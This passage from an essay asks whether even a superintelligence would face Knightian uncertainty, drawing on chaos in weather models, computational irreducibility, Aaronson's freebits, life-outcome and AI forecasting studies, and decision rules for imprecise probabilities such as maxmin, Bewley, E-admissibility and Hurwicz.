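AI weather models are also a poor guide to this question because they don't reproduce the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig tested six. Some behaved as if reducing the starting errors could extend a forecast indefinitely. Others seemed to have a limit, but it came from numerical noise, which disappeared in two models when Selz and Craig ran them on a different kind of processor.

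Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, blame the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They trained networks to run the weather backwards, and one could reconstruct the past for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for predicting the future. Running real weather backwards should be practically impossible, because friction and similar processes destroy information and reversing them makes errors grow explosively, so the networks had apparently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

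Hassanzadeh and colleagues also tested their explanation on a simplified set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design trained on everything showed rapid error growth, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the version that steps forward 1 hour at a time did so for only 2. Some of that drop may come from mistakes the 1-hour version adds at each step, since it takes 24 steps to cover a day.

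These results are encouraging for large-scale forecasts, because a reasoner with abundant data can ignore details that would make its forecast worse. They don't show that those details stop mattering in the real atmosphere. It is still probably impossible to forecast a particular storm a month ahead, though the evidence for this comes largely from simulations.

### Odds that survive the horizon

A forecaster who can't predict the weather on a given day next month can still give odds for it. Weather services run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and use the results to estimate the probability of rain. When the atmosphere is hard to predict, the forecasts spread out and the probabilities become less extreme. Palmer describes relief agencies that choose a threshold probability for an extreme event in advance and send supplies when the forecast passes it. For dates further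 ahead, a forecaster can use the record of how often it has rained at that time of year.

A simple piece of arithmetic shows how exact such odds can be. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and keep going. Starting from 0.3, the next values are roughly 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02 and 0.09. To see why this is unpredictable, write *x* as sin²(90° × y), where *y* also lies between 0 and 1. Each step then has a simple effect on *y*:

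- If *y* is at most 1/2, it doubles.
- If *y* is above 1/2, it becomes 2 − 2y.

An error in *y* therefore doubles at every step. Someone who knows the starting value to 15 decimal places knows nothing useful about *y* after about 50 steps, because 2^50 is about 10^15.

But the same rule also determines the long-run probabilities. Each step stretches the range between 0 and 1 to twice its length and folds it in half, so it covers every part of the range exactly twice. If *y* is equally likely to be anywhere in the range before a step, it is therefore equally likely to be anywhere in it afterwards. *x* is below 1/4 when sin(90° × *y*) is below 1/2, which happens when 90° × *y* is below 30°, or *y* is below 1/3. So the long-run chance that *x* is below 1/4 is exactly 1/3.

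Chaos can even remove disagreement about probabilities without any new observations. Suppose every member of a committee knows *y* started between 0.2 and 0.201, but some think it was probably near the bottom of that range and others near the top. After 10 steps they may still give quite different odds. After 30 steps, the rule has stretched their small range to about a million times the length of the whole interval and folded it repeatedly, so members with reasonably smooth opinions will all say 1/3. Something similar helps to explain why dice have reliable odds even though nobody knows exactly how a hand will throw them. The exceptions are members with unreasonably exact opinions. For example, a member who is certain that *y* started at exactly 0.2 would expect it to alternate between 0.4 and 0.8 forever, so that *x* would never be below 1/4 again.

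In an appendix, Heninger treats the pinball as a quantum object, whose position is a spread of possibilities. After 12 bounces the spread is several centimetres wide, and a bounce or two later the ball could be almost anywhere on the table. He thinks even a superintelligence probably couldn't predict where the ball would turn up. But the equations give the probability of each place, so this too is risk rather than Knightian uncertainty.

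### When the odds themselves shift

Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos whose statistics are also unpredictable. In non-stationary chaos, the long-run pattern itself changes unpredictably. Multistable chaos has several possible long-run patterns, and which one occurs depends on how the system starts.

If the multiplier in the rule for *x* is 3.5 instead of 4, *x* soon settles into a cycle of about 0.501, 0.875, 0.383 and 0.827. The long-run chance that *x* is below 1/4 is then 0 instead of 1/3. If the multiplier drifted over time, the odds would change too.

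Whether that leaves a reasoner without probabilities depends on what changes the multiplier. If a second system with stable statistics changes it, the reasoner can study both systems together and average over the changes. But the frequency of heatwaves in 2100 depends partly on emissions, which depend on policies and inventions that don't exist yet. A superintelligence might know very well how the climate responds to each level of emissions and still have no well-grounded probabilities for how frequent heatwaves will be. The uncertainty would then come from the policies and inventions, as Shackle thought, rather than from the chaos.

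A system that can settle into more than one long-run pattern can still have well-defined odds. For example, a steel pendulum that swings over three magnets eventually stops above one of them. In some areas, the starting points that lead to each magnet are mixed so finely that no measurement can separate them, but any small patch contains all three kinds in fairly steady proportions, which are the odds. Where the starting points aren't finely mixed, a more precise measurement reveals where the pendulum will stop.

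Probabilities are harder to assign when nobody has a good idea of which starting conditions lead to which outcomes. The Atlantic current that carries warm water north may have a strong state and a weak one. Past switches between them mostly happened under ice-age conditions, so they are uncertain evidence about a warming world. A superintelligence could build far better ocean models than ours, but its probability of a switch this century might still depend on modeling choices that the evidence didn't settle.

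### Processes without a shortcut

Some processes are hard to predict even if the forecaster knows the starting point exactly, because they are computationally irreducible and offer no shortcut. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram introduced that term, and his best-known candidate is Rule 30, which works on a row of black and white cells. To find a cell's colour in the next row, look at that cell and its two neighbours:

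- If the left neighbour is white, the new cell is black when the cell itself or its right neighbour is black, and otherwise white.
- If the left neighbour is black, the colours are the other way round.

With 1 for black and 0 for white, the first four rows grown from a single black cell are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and has no obvious pattern.

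The obvious way to find the millionth cell in the middle column of the cellular automaton Rule 30 is to work out about 500 billion cells. Finding the 10^30th this way would take more than 10^34 years on a computer that worked out 10^18 cells a second, and a computer a million times faster would get only a thousand times further down the column in the same time. Nobody has proved that a substantially faster method is impossible, and in 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling the question. A superintelligence might find such a method.

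If there is no shortcut, the reasoner doesn't know the colour of the 10^30th cell, even though the rule and the first row already determine it. In Kay and King's terms this is a puzzle, though one too long to solve. Standard Bayesian theory requires a credence of 0 or 1 in any mathematical claim of this kind, because logic excludes the alternative. No physical reasoner can meet that standard, so a superintelligence would still have to be uncertain about some claims that follow from what it knows.

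The reasoner could still have a good probability for a middle cell that nobody has reached. The two colours are almost evenly balanced in the first billion middle cells, so 1/2 is an obvious choice. The reasoner can check this by giving 1/2 to many cells just out of reach and working them out later. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Nate Soares and colleagues described logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical claims. They showed that no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited sum. If no such strategy can find a pattern in a sequence, the method's probabilities approach the true long-run frequency. The method needs far too much computing to use, and its guarantees give little indication of how soon it becomes reliable, but it shows that uncertainty about settled facts can follow strict rules.

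This weakens the argument by Townsend and colleagues that irreducibility limits what AI can do for entrepreneurs. In an irreducible market, a firm can't learn the outcome much before it happens, but it may still be able to know the odds. Nobody can follow every molecule of air in a tyre, but a gauge and basic physics are enough to predict how the pressure changes on a hot day. A superintelligence could simulate thousands of simplified versions of the market and estimate the odds from how often each outcome occurs. Those estimates would be good if the omitted details didn't matter much. Nobody can run the full market in advance to check, so the uncertainty that might be Knightian is whether the simplification leaves out something important.

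### Aaronson's freebits

Chaos and computational irreducibility still allow probabilities because both arise in systems that follow definite rules. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that physics itself might contain uncertainty without probabilities, and asked whether a brain could be unpredictable in a stronger sense than a radioactive atom.

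Quantum mechanics gives exact probabilities for the outcome of any measurement on a particle if you know the particle's state. You can usually learn the state from how the particle was prepared. If you know nothing about its preparation, you can't find the state by measuring many copies, because the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state. Aaronson imagined particles that have carried their states since the early universe, with no record of what those states are. He called such a quantum bit a freebit. The most complete description of a freebit would be a set of possible states with no probabilities attached, much like a credal set. If a brain amplified a freebit until it determined whether a neuron fired, even the best possible forecaster might lack probabilities for what the person did next. Aaronson presented this idea as speculation and suggested light left over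 from the Big Bang as a possible source of freebits.

Biologists could test whether the brain amplifies atomic-scale uncertainty enough to affect behaviour. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and they find it plausible that chaos in the brain amplifies uncertainty at the scale of atoms. But they say nobody knows whether the amplification reaches behaviour or whether some less chaotic level in between stops it.

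Physicists can also object that they do have probabilities for these particles. Someone who knows nothing about a quantum bit can give each result of a measurement a probability of 1/2, by symmetry. A defender of sets of probabilities may reject that reasoning, which resembles Laplace's principle for the urns. However, astronomers have measured vast numbers of photons from the Big Bang and found very regular statistics. A photon that reaches a brain belongs to the same class as those that reach a telescope, unless there is some reason to think it special.

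A bigger problem is that a brain also contains a lot of ordinary noise. Suppose a neuron fires if a freebit matches a random bit produced by heat in the brain. Nobody knows the odds for the freebit, but the heat bit is independent of it and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the neuron fires with a probability of exactly 1/2 whatever the freebit's state. The freebit can determine whether the neuron fires in a particular case without changing the odds. Real neurons are less tidy, but the effect would be similar wherever ordinary noise strongly influenced the outcome. Such noise is plentiful, since a warm room contains more than a million times as many photons as the same volume of space holds from the Big Bang.

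Aaronson also discussed the objection that his account would apply to the weather as well as to brains. If freebits can affect whether a neuron fires, they can presumably affect whether a storm forms. Yet forecasters' probabilities of rain match how often it rains quite well, so if freebits do affect the weather, they haven't prevented usable probabilistic forecasts.

### Telling the two apart

A good way to test whether an unpredictable process has odds is to publish probabilities and compare them with how often the events occur. Short-range weather forecasts have passed that test many times, so the weather is a clear case of risk, wherever its forecast horizon lies. Whether Lorenz's limit exists is a separate question that bigger computers could help answer. Selz and Craig's finest simulation, which represents large clouds directly, needed too much computing power for the 45-day runs they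 used to measure the limit. Repeating those runs at that resolution, from many dates, would show whether the horizon still levels off.

A system could test its credences about irreducible processes by predicting the results of thousands of different computations and then running them. If about 70 per cent of the results to which it gave a credence of 0.7 occurred, even for unfamiliar kinds of computation, its uncertainty would be ordinary risk. If its credences were reliable only for computations like those it had already run, irreducibility would leave it without reliable probabilities for unfamiliar kinds.

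Freebits are easier to rule out than to confirm. If a machine could scan a person's brain without harming it and give probabilities that matched the frequencies of the person's choices as closely as the noise allowed, freebits would make no practical difference. But if the machine failed, the reason might only be that its model of the brain was poor.

Rare changes of pattern, like a switch in the Atlantic current, are the best candidates for Knightian uncertainty here, because there are too few past cases to estimate a probability from their frequency. If several superintelligences of different designs gave probabilities ranging from 5 to 30 per cent for a switch this century, and none could point to evidence that the others had overlooked, they would face Knightian uncertainty, like the two machines that disagreed about copper.

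## What forecasting records show about the limits of data

Weather services can compare their probabilities with what happened on thousands of past days. Records of human affairs are shorter and messier, but they allow two kinds of test. In one, researchers share detailed records of people's lives and score predictions of what happened to each person next. In the other, people and AI systems give probabilities for events in the news, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. If more data and ability would make human affairs predictable, scores on both tests should rise as the records and the forecasters improve.

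### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed several thousand American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Its researchers collected information from parents, teachers and eventually the children, in five rounds up to age 9 and a sixth at age 15. In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues used it for a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, after the study's earlier name. Entrants received the records up to age 9, along with six age-15 outcomes for half of the families, and had to predict those outcomes for other families. The outcomes included the child's school grades and whether the household had been through material hardship.

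According to *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), 160 teams built models, and the best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark's. For grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child and 2,121 children to learn from. The best model had an R² of 0.19 on children it had not seen. This means its squared errors were 19 per cent smaller than those from guessing the average grade for every child, so its typical error was only 10 per cent smaller.

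*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists several proposed explanations for why children's outcomes are hard to predict. Researchers may understand child development less well than they thought, a few thousand children may be too few for machine learning, or the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable. A superintelligence with abundant data could overcome the first two problems but not the third.

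In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed families to learn why children's outcomes were hard to predict. They held 114 interviews in 40 families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or much worse than the best model predicted. One boy, called Charles in the paper, attended an online school, usually from the dining room, where his parents could watch him. In the term for which the study recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games there. His average was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the model had predicted 3.15. His mother then stopped letting him work in the basement, and his grades recovered.

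Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into irreducible error, which arises because children with identical records can have different outcomes, and learning error, which arises because a model's prediction can differ from the true average outcome for those children. Suppose half of the children with a certain record get a grade point average of 2.5 and half get 3.5, and a model predicts 2.8 for all of them. Its expected squared error is (0.3² + 0.7²)/2, or 0.29. Of this, 0.25 is irreducible, because even the best prediction, 3.0, would be off by 0.5 every time. The other 0.04 is learning error, the square of the 0.2 difference between the model's prediction and 3.0.

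Charles's move to the basement added to the irreducible error because it happened years after the last records available to the model. In other families, the survey hadn't asked about something important, such as the elderly neighbour who got one girl ready for school each morning, or had asked too crudely.

Learning error was hard to avoid too. Even if an expert cut the features to 1,000, a model that included only their separate and pairwise effects would have to estimate 500,500 quantities from data on 2,121 children. More data could mean records of more children, which would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. It could also mean more features about each child, which could reduce irreducible error but would give the model more to learn, so its predictions could get worse unless the number of children also grew.

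### Irreducible relative to what?

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling an outcome unpredictable because people have failed to predict it. They argue that "irreducible" always means irreducible relative to a particular set of information. They split the error in a prediction into four parts:

- The model may have the wrong form, so that it would mispredict even with perfect data.
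- Researchers may have measured the outcome badly, so that the model learned from wrong answers.
- They may have left out relevant features or measured them badly.
- Some randomness may remain even if everything else is perfect.

Only the last part is irreducible in principle. Yan and Rahal say nobody can tell how large it is, because nobody can know that the other three have shrunk to zero.

Yan and Rahal's disagreement with Lundberg and colleagues is smaller than it sounds, because Lundberg and colleagues also define irreducible error by the features a model has, and say that changing the task can reduce it. If nobody can locate the ceiling on prediction, nobody can know that it is high either, and Yan and Rahal's suggestion that life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict is only a hope. The information a forecaster can have also depends on the date of the forecast, not just on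 the instruments. A sensor in Charles's house could have detected the move to the basement on the day it happened, but no sensor could have detected it when he was 9.

These results do not establish Knightian uncertainty, since a model with a low R² may still give accurate probabilities. The Challenge provides some evidence that the models largely agreed on the odds, since the size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique.

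The Challenge was also easier than real forecasting in one way. Yan and Rahal's decomposition assumes that the true relationship between features and outcomes doesn't change. The Challenge's design made this nearly true, because entrants learned from children who turned 15 in the same years as the children whose outcomes they predicted. Someone forecasting when the children were 9 could have learned only from older children, and would have had to guess how smartphones might change the relationship.

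### Larger records and newer models

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the Challenge had picked unusually difficult outcomes. It used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes included whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53), all of which tend to change slowly or in a regular way.

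Complicated models rarely helped, with a median advantage of 0.01 over a model with a single feature. For height, the full procedure did much better than the single-feature model, but Cantrell and colleagues found that a model with two features, the child's sex and height percentile at age 9, matched its score of 0.62. The single-feature model was among the procedure's candidates, yet it beat the model the procedure chose for 31 per cent of the 484 outcomes. With so few families, the procedure often failed to identify its best model. Cantrell and colleagues note that newer methods, larger samples or a horizon shorter than six years might give better results.

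*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that directly tested the effect of sample size. Using information up to 2020, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used government registers, with about 4 million people to learn from. Others used a survey that covered values, health and plans, with known outcomes for only 987 people.

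The contest used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the people who had a child without flagging many who didn't.

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People to learn from | about 4 million | 987 |
| Best F1 score | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Share of new parents the best model found | 64 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Share of those it flagged who had a child | 55 per cent | 91 per cent |

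The two scores aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey score fell to 0.63. But the survey model still made smaller errors when they tested both models on the same people. Its advantage came largely from asking people whether and when they intended to have children. A model that used only the answers to that question scored 0.64 on the original sample. The register model improved little with data on more than about 100,000 people. Millions of extra records improved predictions less than that one question did, so a superintelligence predicting births would benefit from asking it.

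More sophisticated models didn't help much either. Combinations of decision trees, an established method, won both parts of the contest. A language model that one team tuned on life histories written as text scored 0.57 on the register data, as did a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, trained on sequences of life events. Others are still working with language models. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, tuned one with 24 billion parameters on surveys that follow people over time, using what it had learned from other text to make up for the small samples. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) found that pretrained models worked well on Swedish registers rewritten as text. Pretraining is a sensible way to reduce learning error, but it can't provide data on events that haven't happened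 yet.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best possible score. They simulated people whose age, relationships and intentions were fully known and who always acted on their intentions. Chance determined the month of conception, whether the pregnancy survived and whether contraception failed. Even a model with all the relevant facts scored only 0.86 to 0.94 on a sample like the survey's, depending on how many births resulted from failed contraception. The best real model scored well below that, so either its data and methods were imperfect or chance also matters in other parts of life. For example, some couples who had a child in 2023 had probably not met by the end of 2020.

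But the chance in this simulation is ordinary risk. Sivak and colleagues could calculate a ceiling only because medical research had already established the odds of conceiving in a given month and of carrying a pregnancy to term. Where they lacked good figures, as with failed contraception, the ceiling became a range.

### AI forecasters against people

Forecasters in tournaments on world events give explicit probabilities, so their records are more directly relevant to the dispute about Knightian uncertainty. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The human standard is the superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier tournaments.

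The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best language model on its benchmark, ForecastBench, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The gap was already modest, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.081 by giving every event either a 91 or a 9 per cent chance, and about 0.101 by using 89 and 11 per cent. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested that they would match superforecasters in late 2026.

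They seem to have done so slightly earlier. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being better. For Cassi AI's system, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer different questions. The benchmark adjusts for question difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites a leaderboard on which superforecasters still led 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from prediction markets, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The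 company has an interest in the answer, but its objection to the old human scores is fair, and the institute has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Some of the forecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench's prediction-market questions comes from the current market price, which they are given and which already combines many people's judgements. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested scored worse than that price, and none beat it by more than luck would explain across so many tests. An unreviewed company preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about general-purpose models and found no improvement as they grew.

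Other tournaments also show rapid progress. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AI systems trailed professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, with the widest gap in the last quarter. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still put humans ahead and projected that AI would pass its professionals in mid-2027. But in September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the platform's seasonal cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The same article reports that a developer at Preseen, a forecasting startup, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. Profits like that require disagreeing with the price and being right, so specialised systems may use information that the market price doesn't reflect. But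 this was the sixth-best return in that market's history, and the best results among so many traders are always partly due to luck.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls tournament results like these closer to exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. He still thinks AI systems have become hard to beat, mainly because they can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

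### Calibration

A Brier score combines how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones with how well calibrated the forecaster is, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often events occur. Suppose that half of the events in a tournament occur. One forecaster gives every event a 50 per cent chance. Another gives half of the events a 90 per cent chance and the rest 10 per cent, but 70 per cent of the first group occur and 30 per cent of the second. Both forecasters score 0.25. The first is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about which events will occur. The second knows much more about that but gives probabilities that are too extreme.

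Whether a reasoner faces Knightian uncertainty depends more on its calibration than on how much data it has. Calibration is easy on familiar questions, where anyone can quote the usual frequency, and harder to maintain on unfamiliar ones. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that AI systems are sometimes too confident, as people are. A steady bias is easy to correct. If events to which a system gives 90 per cent keep happening 80 per cent of the time, its users can read 90 as 80. They can't make this correction reliably when the bias changes in ways that nobody can anticipate.

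### Longer horizons

Accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead, but skill can slow the decline. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which Hindustan Times describes, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. If a superintelligence improved on superforecasters by the same factor of five, it would do as well at 1,500 days, or about four years, though nothing in the study shows that the factor would repeat.

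*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) argues that, in general, predictions get worse with time because a longer gap between the data and the outcome leaves more shocks unobserved. As the gap grows, the probabilities given by someone who knows the odds move towards the usual frequencies, much as a forecast for a day next month falls back on the normal rainfall for the season. An American political analyst might give one party a 70 per cent chance of winning next month's presidential election and about 50 per cent for the election after next. For 2100, she would also have to consider whether the party will exist and whether the country will still elect presidents. The loss of accuracy over the first few elections is ordinary risk, but by 2100 it isn't clear which frequency she should fall back on.

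Long-range forecasts are also slow to check. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI forecasting system took five minutes to give a 7 per cent probability that a new project would help to halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. Even in 2040, one outcome would be weak evidence of whether 7 per cent was a better estimate than 12. Separating those two figures with reasonable confidence would take well over a hundred independent forecasts of the same kind. Long-range forecasts are seldom independent, because one war or pandemic changes the answers to thousands of questions at once. Ten thousand forecasts for 2040 would provide far fewer than ten thousand independent tests.

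### Questions that tournaments don't ask

Whoever writes a tournament question decides in advance what might happen and how to tell whether it did. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. A system can do very well on such questions without being able to think of a possibility that nobody has listed. Tournaments also leave out Kay and King's mysteries, where the question itself may stop making sense, because organisers need questions that they can settle. The forecast about colds is already close to the limit of what they can settle, since the system's explanation included the caveat that the United States doesn't routinely measure how many people catch them.

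Decisions also depend on conditional questions, which tournaments mostly leave out. A government considering a vaccine mandate, for example, wants to know what would happen with it and without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement. However good the systems become, at most one of the two forecasts about the mandate can be checked against an outcome, because the government can't both impose the mandate and not impose it.

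Some of these gaps could narrow. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains language models on open-ended questions, in the hope that they will think of possibilities that people miss. According to its introduction, social systems have a ceiling on predictability, but nobody yet knows where it lies. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can now write their own questions about the future and give probabilities for the answers. A tournament could score both the probabilities and the questions, judging the questions by whether they covered the developments that later mattered most.

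### A record that could decide it

The forecasting tournaments support those who expect sharp probabilities, at least for clearly defined questions that resolve within months. Systems from several companies have come close to the best human forecasters within about two years, and more computing power and research have clearly helped. The life-outcome studies mostly show that individual outcomes are hard to predict, which one would expect even if the odds were well grounded, so they are weaker evidence for Kay and King than they first appear. Their evidence about the odds counts against Kay and King, since different methods tended to fail on the same people in both contests. The tournaments also give Kay and King's side little direct support, because they leave out most of the cases it cares about.

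A more decisive record would track the same forecasters over several time horizons. Separately built AI systems could each register probabilities with an outside body for thousands of events one, five and twenty years ahead, including events chosen by the other systems. If their twenty-year probabilities were less extreme but agreed with one another and matched how often the events happened, the uncertainty would be ordinary risk. If instead systems with equally good one-year records gave very different twenty-year probabilities for the same events, and none could say in advance which kinds of forecast would fail, they would face Knightian uncertainty despite having far more data than any person.

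Researchers could run a smaller version of this test now with the Dutch registers, most of which go back to about 1995. They could train a model on births from 1996 to 1998 and use it to forecast each of the eight three-year periods from 1999 to 2022, giving it current data on each person but not retraining it on later births. If the error in its probabilities grew steadily, a forecaster could correct for it. If the probabilities stayed accurate for fifteen years and then failed in a way that nothing in the earlier record suggested, more data of the same kind would not have helped. Eight periods in one country would be a small sample, but researchers could add data from the Nordic countries, which also keep registers.

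## How an agent can choose without a single probability

A forecaster can simply report a range of probabilities, but an agent with the same range still has to act. Suppose its credences in some event run from 0.3 to 0.7 and no evidence it could get would narrow them. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing in that position, and these rules lead to different choices even for a simple bet.

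The bet wins 100 dollars if the event happens and loses 60 dollars if it doesn't. If the event has probability *p*, the bet's expected value is

100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60

The bet's expected value is −12 dollars when *p* is 0.3 and 52 dollars when *p* is 0.7, and it breaks even at 0.375. An agent with a single probability of 0.5 values the bet at 20 dollars and accepts it.

### Four rules

The best-known rule is maxmin expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, started from Ellsberg's urns. They suggested that a bettor who knows too little about the unknown urn to form one prior considers a whole set of them. Because she dislikes uncertainty, she judges each bet by the lowest expected utility that any prior in the set gives it:

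V(f) = the minimum of E_p[u(f)] over every p in C

Here *f* is an act, C is the set of probability functions, and E_p[u(f)] is the act's expected utility under *p*. The bet's lowest expected utility across C is −12 and refusing has an expected utility of 0, so a maxmin agent refuses.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences fit this rule, for some set C, exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. These include completeness, transitivity and a weaker form of independence. Independence is the axiom that mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is a sure thing, because an uncertain one can act as a hedge.

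Suppose the agent prefers 40 dollars for certain to a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the event happens, because the ticket's lowest value is 30 dollars. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether it gets the option it chose or a second ticket that pays 100 dollars if the event doesn't happen. Choosing the first ticket is worth exactly 50 dollars, whatever *p* is, while choosing the 40 dollars could be worth as little as 35 dollars. The agent now prefers the first ticket, which is sensible because the uncertainties of the two tickets cancel out.

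The economist Truman Bewley kept independence and gave up completeness. Under the rule in Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which he first circulated in 1986, an agent leaves its status quo *s* for an act *f* only if

E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(s)] for every p in C

The bet beats refusing at 0.7 but not at 0.3, so the agent has no preference between them, whereas the maxmin agent thinks the bet is worse. The agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers, so it refuses. *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000) explains why Bewley added the status quo: an agent with gaps in its preferences could otherwise make a series of choices that contradict one another.

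Isaac Levi's rule is more permissive. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, calls an act E-admissible if it is best under at least one probability function in the set:

for some p in C, E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every available act g

Accepting is best if *p* is above 0.375 and refusing is best if it is below, so the agent may do either.

The last rule mixes the worst case and the best case. Hill traces it to a 1951 article by the economist Leonid Hurwicz:

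H(f) = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility)

The weight α runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the rule becomes maxmin. For the bet, the formula gives 52 − 64α, so the agent accepts if α is below about 0.81 and refuses if it is higher. The rule can also describe people who sometimes prefer unknown odds. Hill reports that when Ellsberg's urns hold ten colours instead of two, people tend to prefer betting on the unknown urn. Suppose the unknown urn could hold any mix and α is 0.8. A 100-dollar ticket on one of its colours then scores 20, whether there are two colours or ten. The same ticket on a known urn with equally common colours scores 50 with two colours and 10 with ten, so the agent prefers the known urn in the first case and the unknown urn in the second.

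The choice among the four rules matters only where the uncertainty lasts, because all four pick the same act whenever one act is best across the whole set of probabilities. If more data narrowed the range to between 0.4 and 0.6, the bet would be worth between 4 and 36 dollars, and an agent using any of the rules would accept it.

### What the agent compares the bet with

Now suppose that doing nothing costs 20 dollars. The maxmin agent accepts the bet, because the bet's lowest expected value is −12 dollars, which is better than −20. Its credences and caution haven't changed. An agent using any of the other rules also accepts, because the bet has a higher expected value than a sure loss of 20 dollars whenever *p* is above 0.25, and every probability in the set is.

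Bewley defines the status quo as whatever the agent was already planning to do, which need not be doing nothing. Suppose the agent has already taken the bet, and someone offers to cancel it for free. Cancelling is better only if *p* is below 0.375, so Bewley's agent keeps a bet that it would have refused if newly offered it, while the maxmin agent cancels.

| Rule | Doing nothing costs 0 | Doing nothing costs 20 | Bet already under way, free to cancel |
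|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp credence of 0.5 | Accept | Accept | Keep |
| Maxmin | Refuse | Accept | Cancel |
| Bewley | Refuse | Accept | Keep |
| E-admissibility | Either | Accept | Either |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | Accept | Accept | Keep |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.9 | Refuse | Accept | Cancel |

Bewley's agent would have to be paid more than 12 dollars to take on the bet and more than 52 dollars to give it up. The sharp agent values the bet at 20 dollars in both cases.

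The two cautious rules also differ on insurance. Suppose a shopkeeper will lose 100 dollars of stock if a river floods, and her credences in a flood run from 0.3 to 0.7. Under maxmin, she will pay up to 70 dollars for full cover. Under Bewley's rule, if she has no cover now, she will buy it only for less than 30 dollars. Bewley points out that a maxmin agent who already has something at stake may behave much like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and this shopkeeper buys insurance as if the chance of a flood were 0.7. He thinks his own rule could help explain why people are reluctant to buy or sell insurance when the odds are vague. But he concedes that it leaves the choice between Ellsberg's urns open, whereas maxmin predicts the pattern that Ellsberg found.

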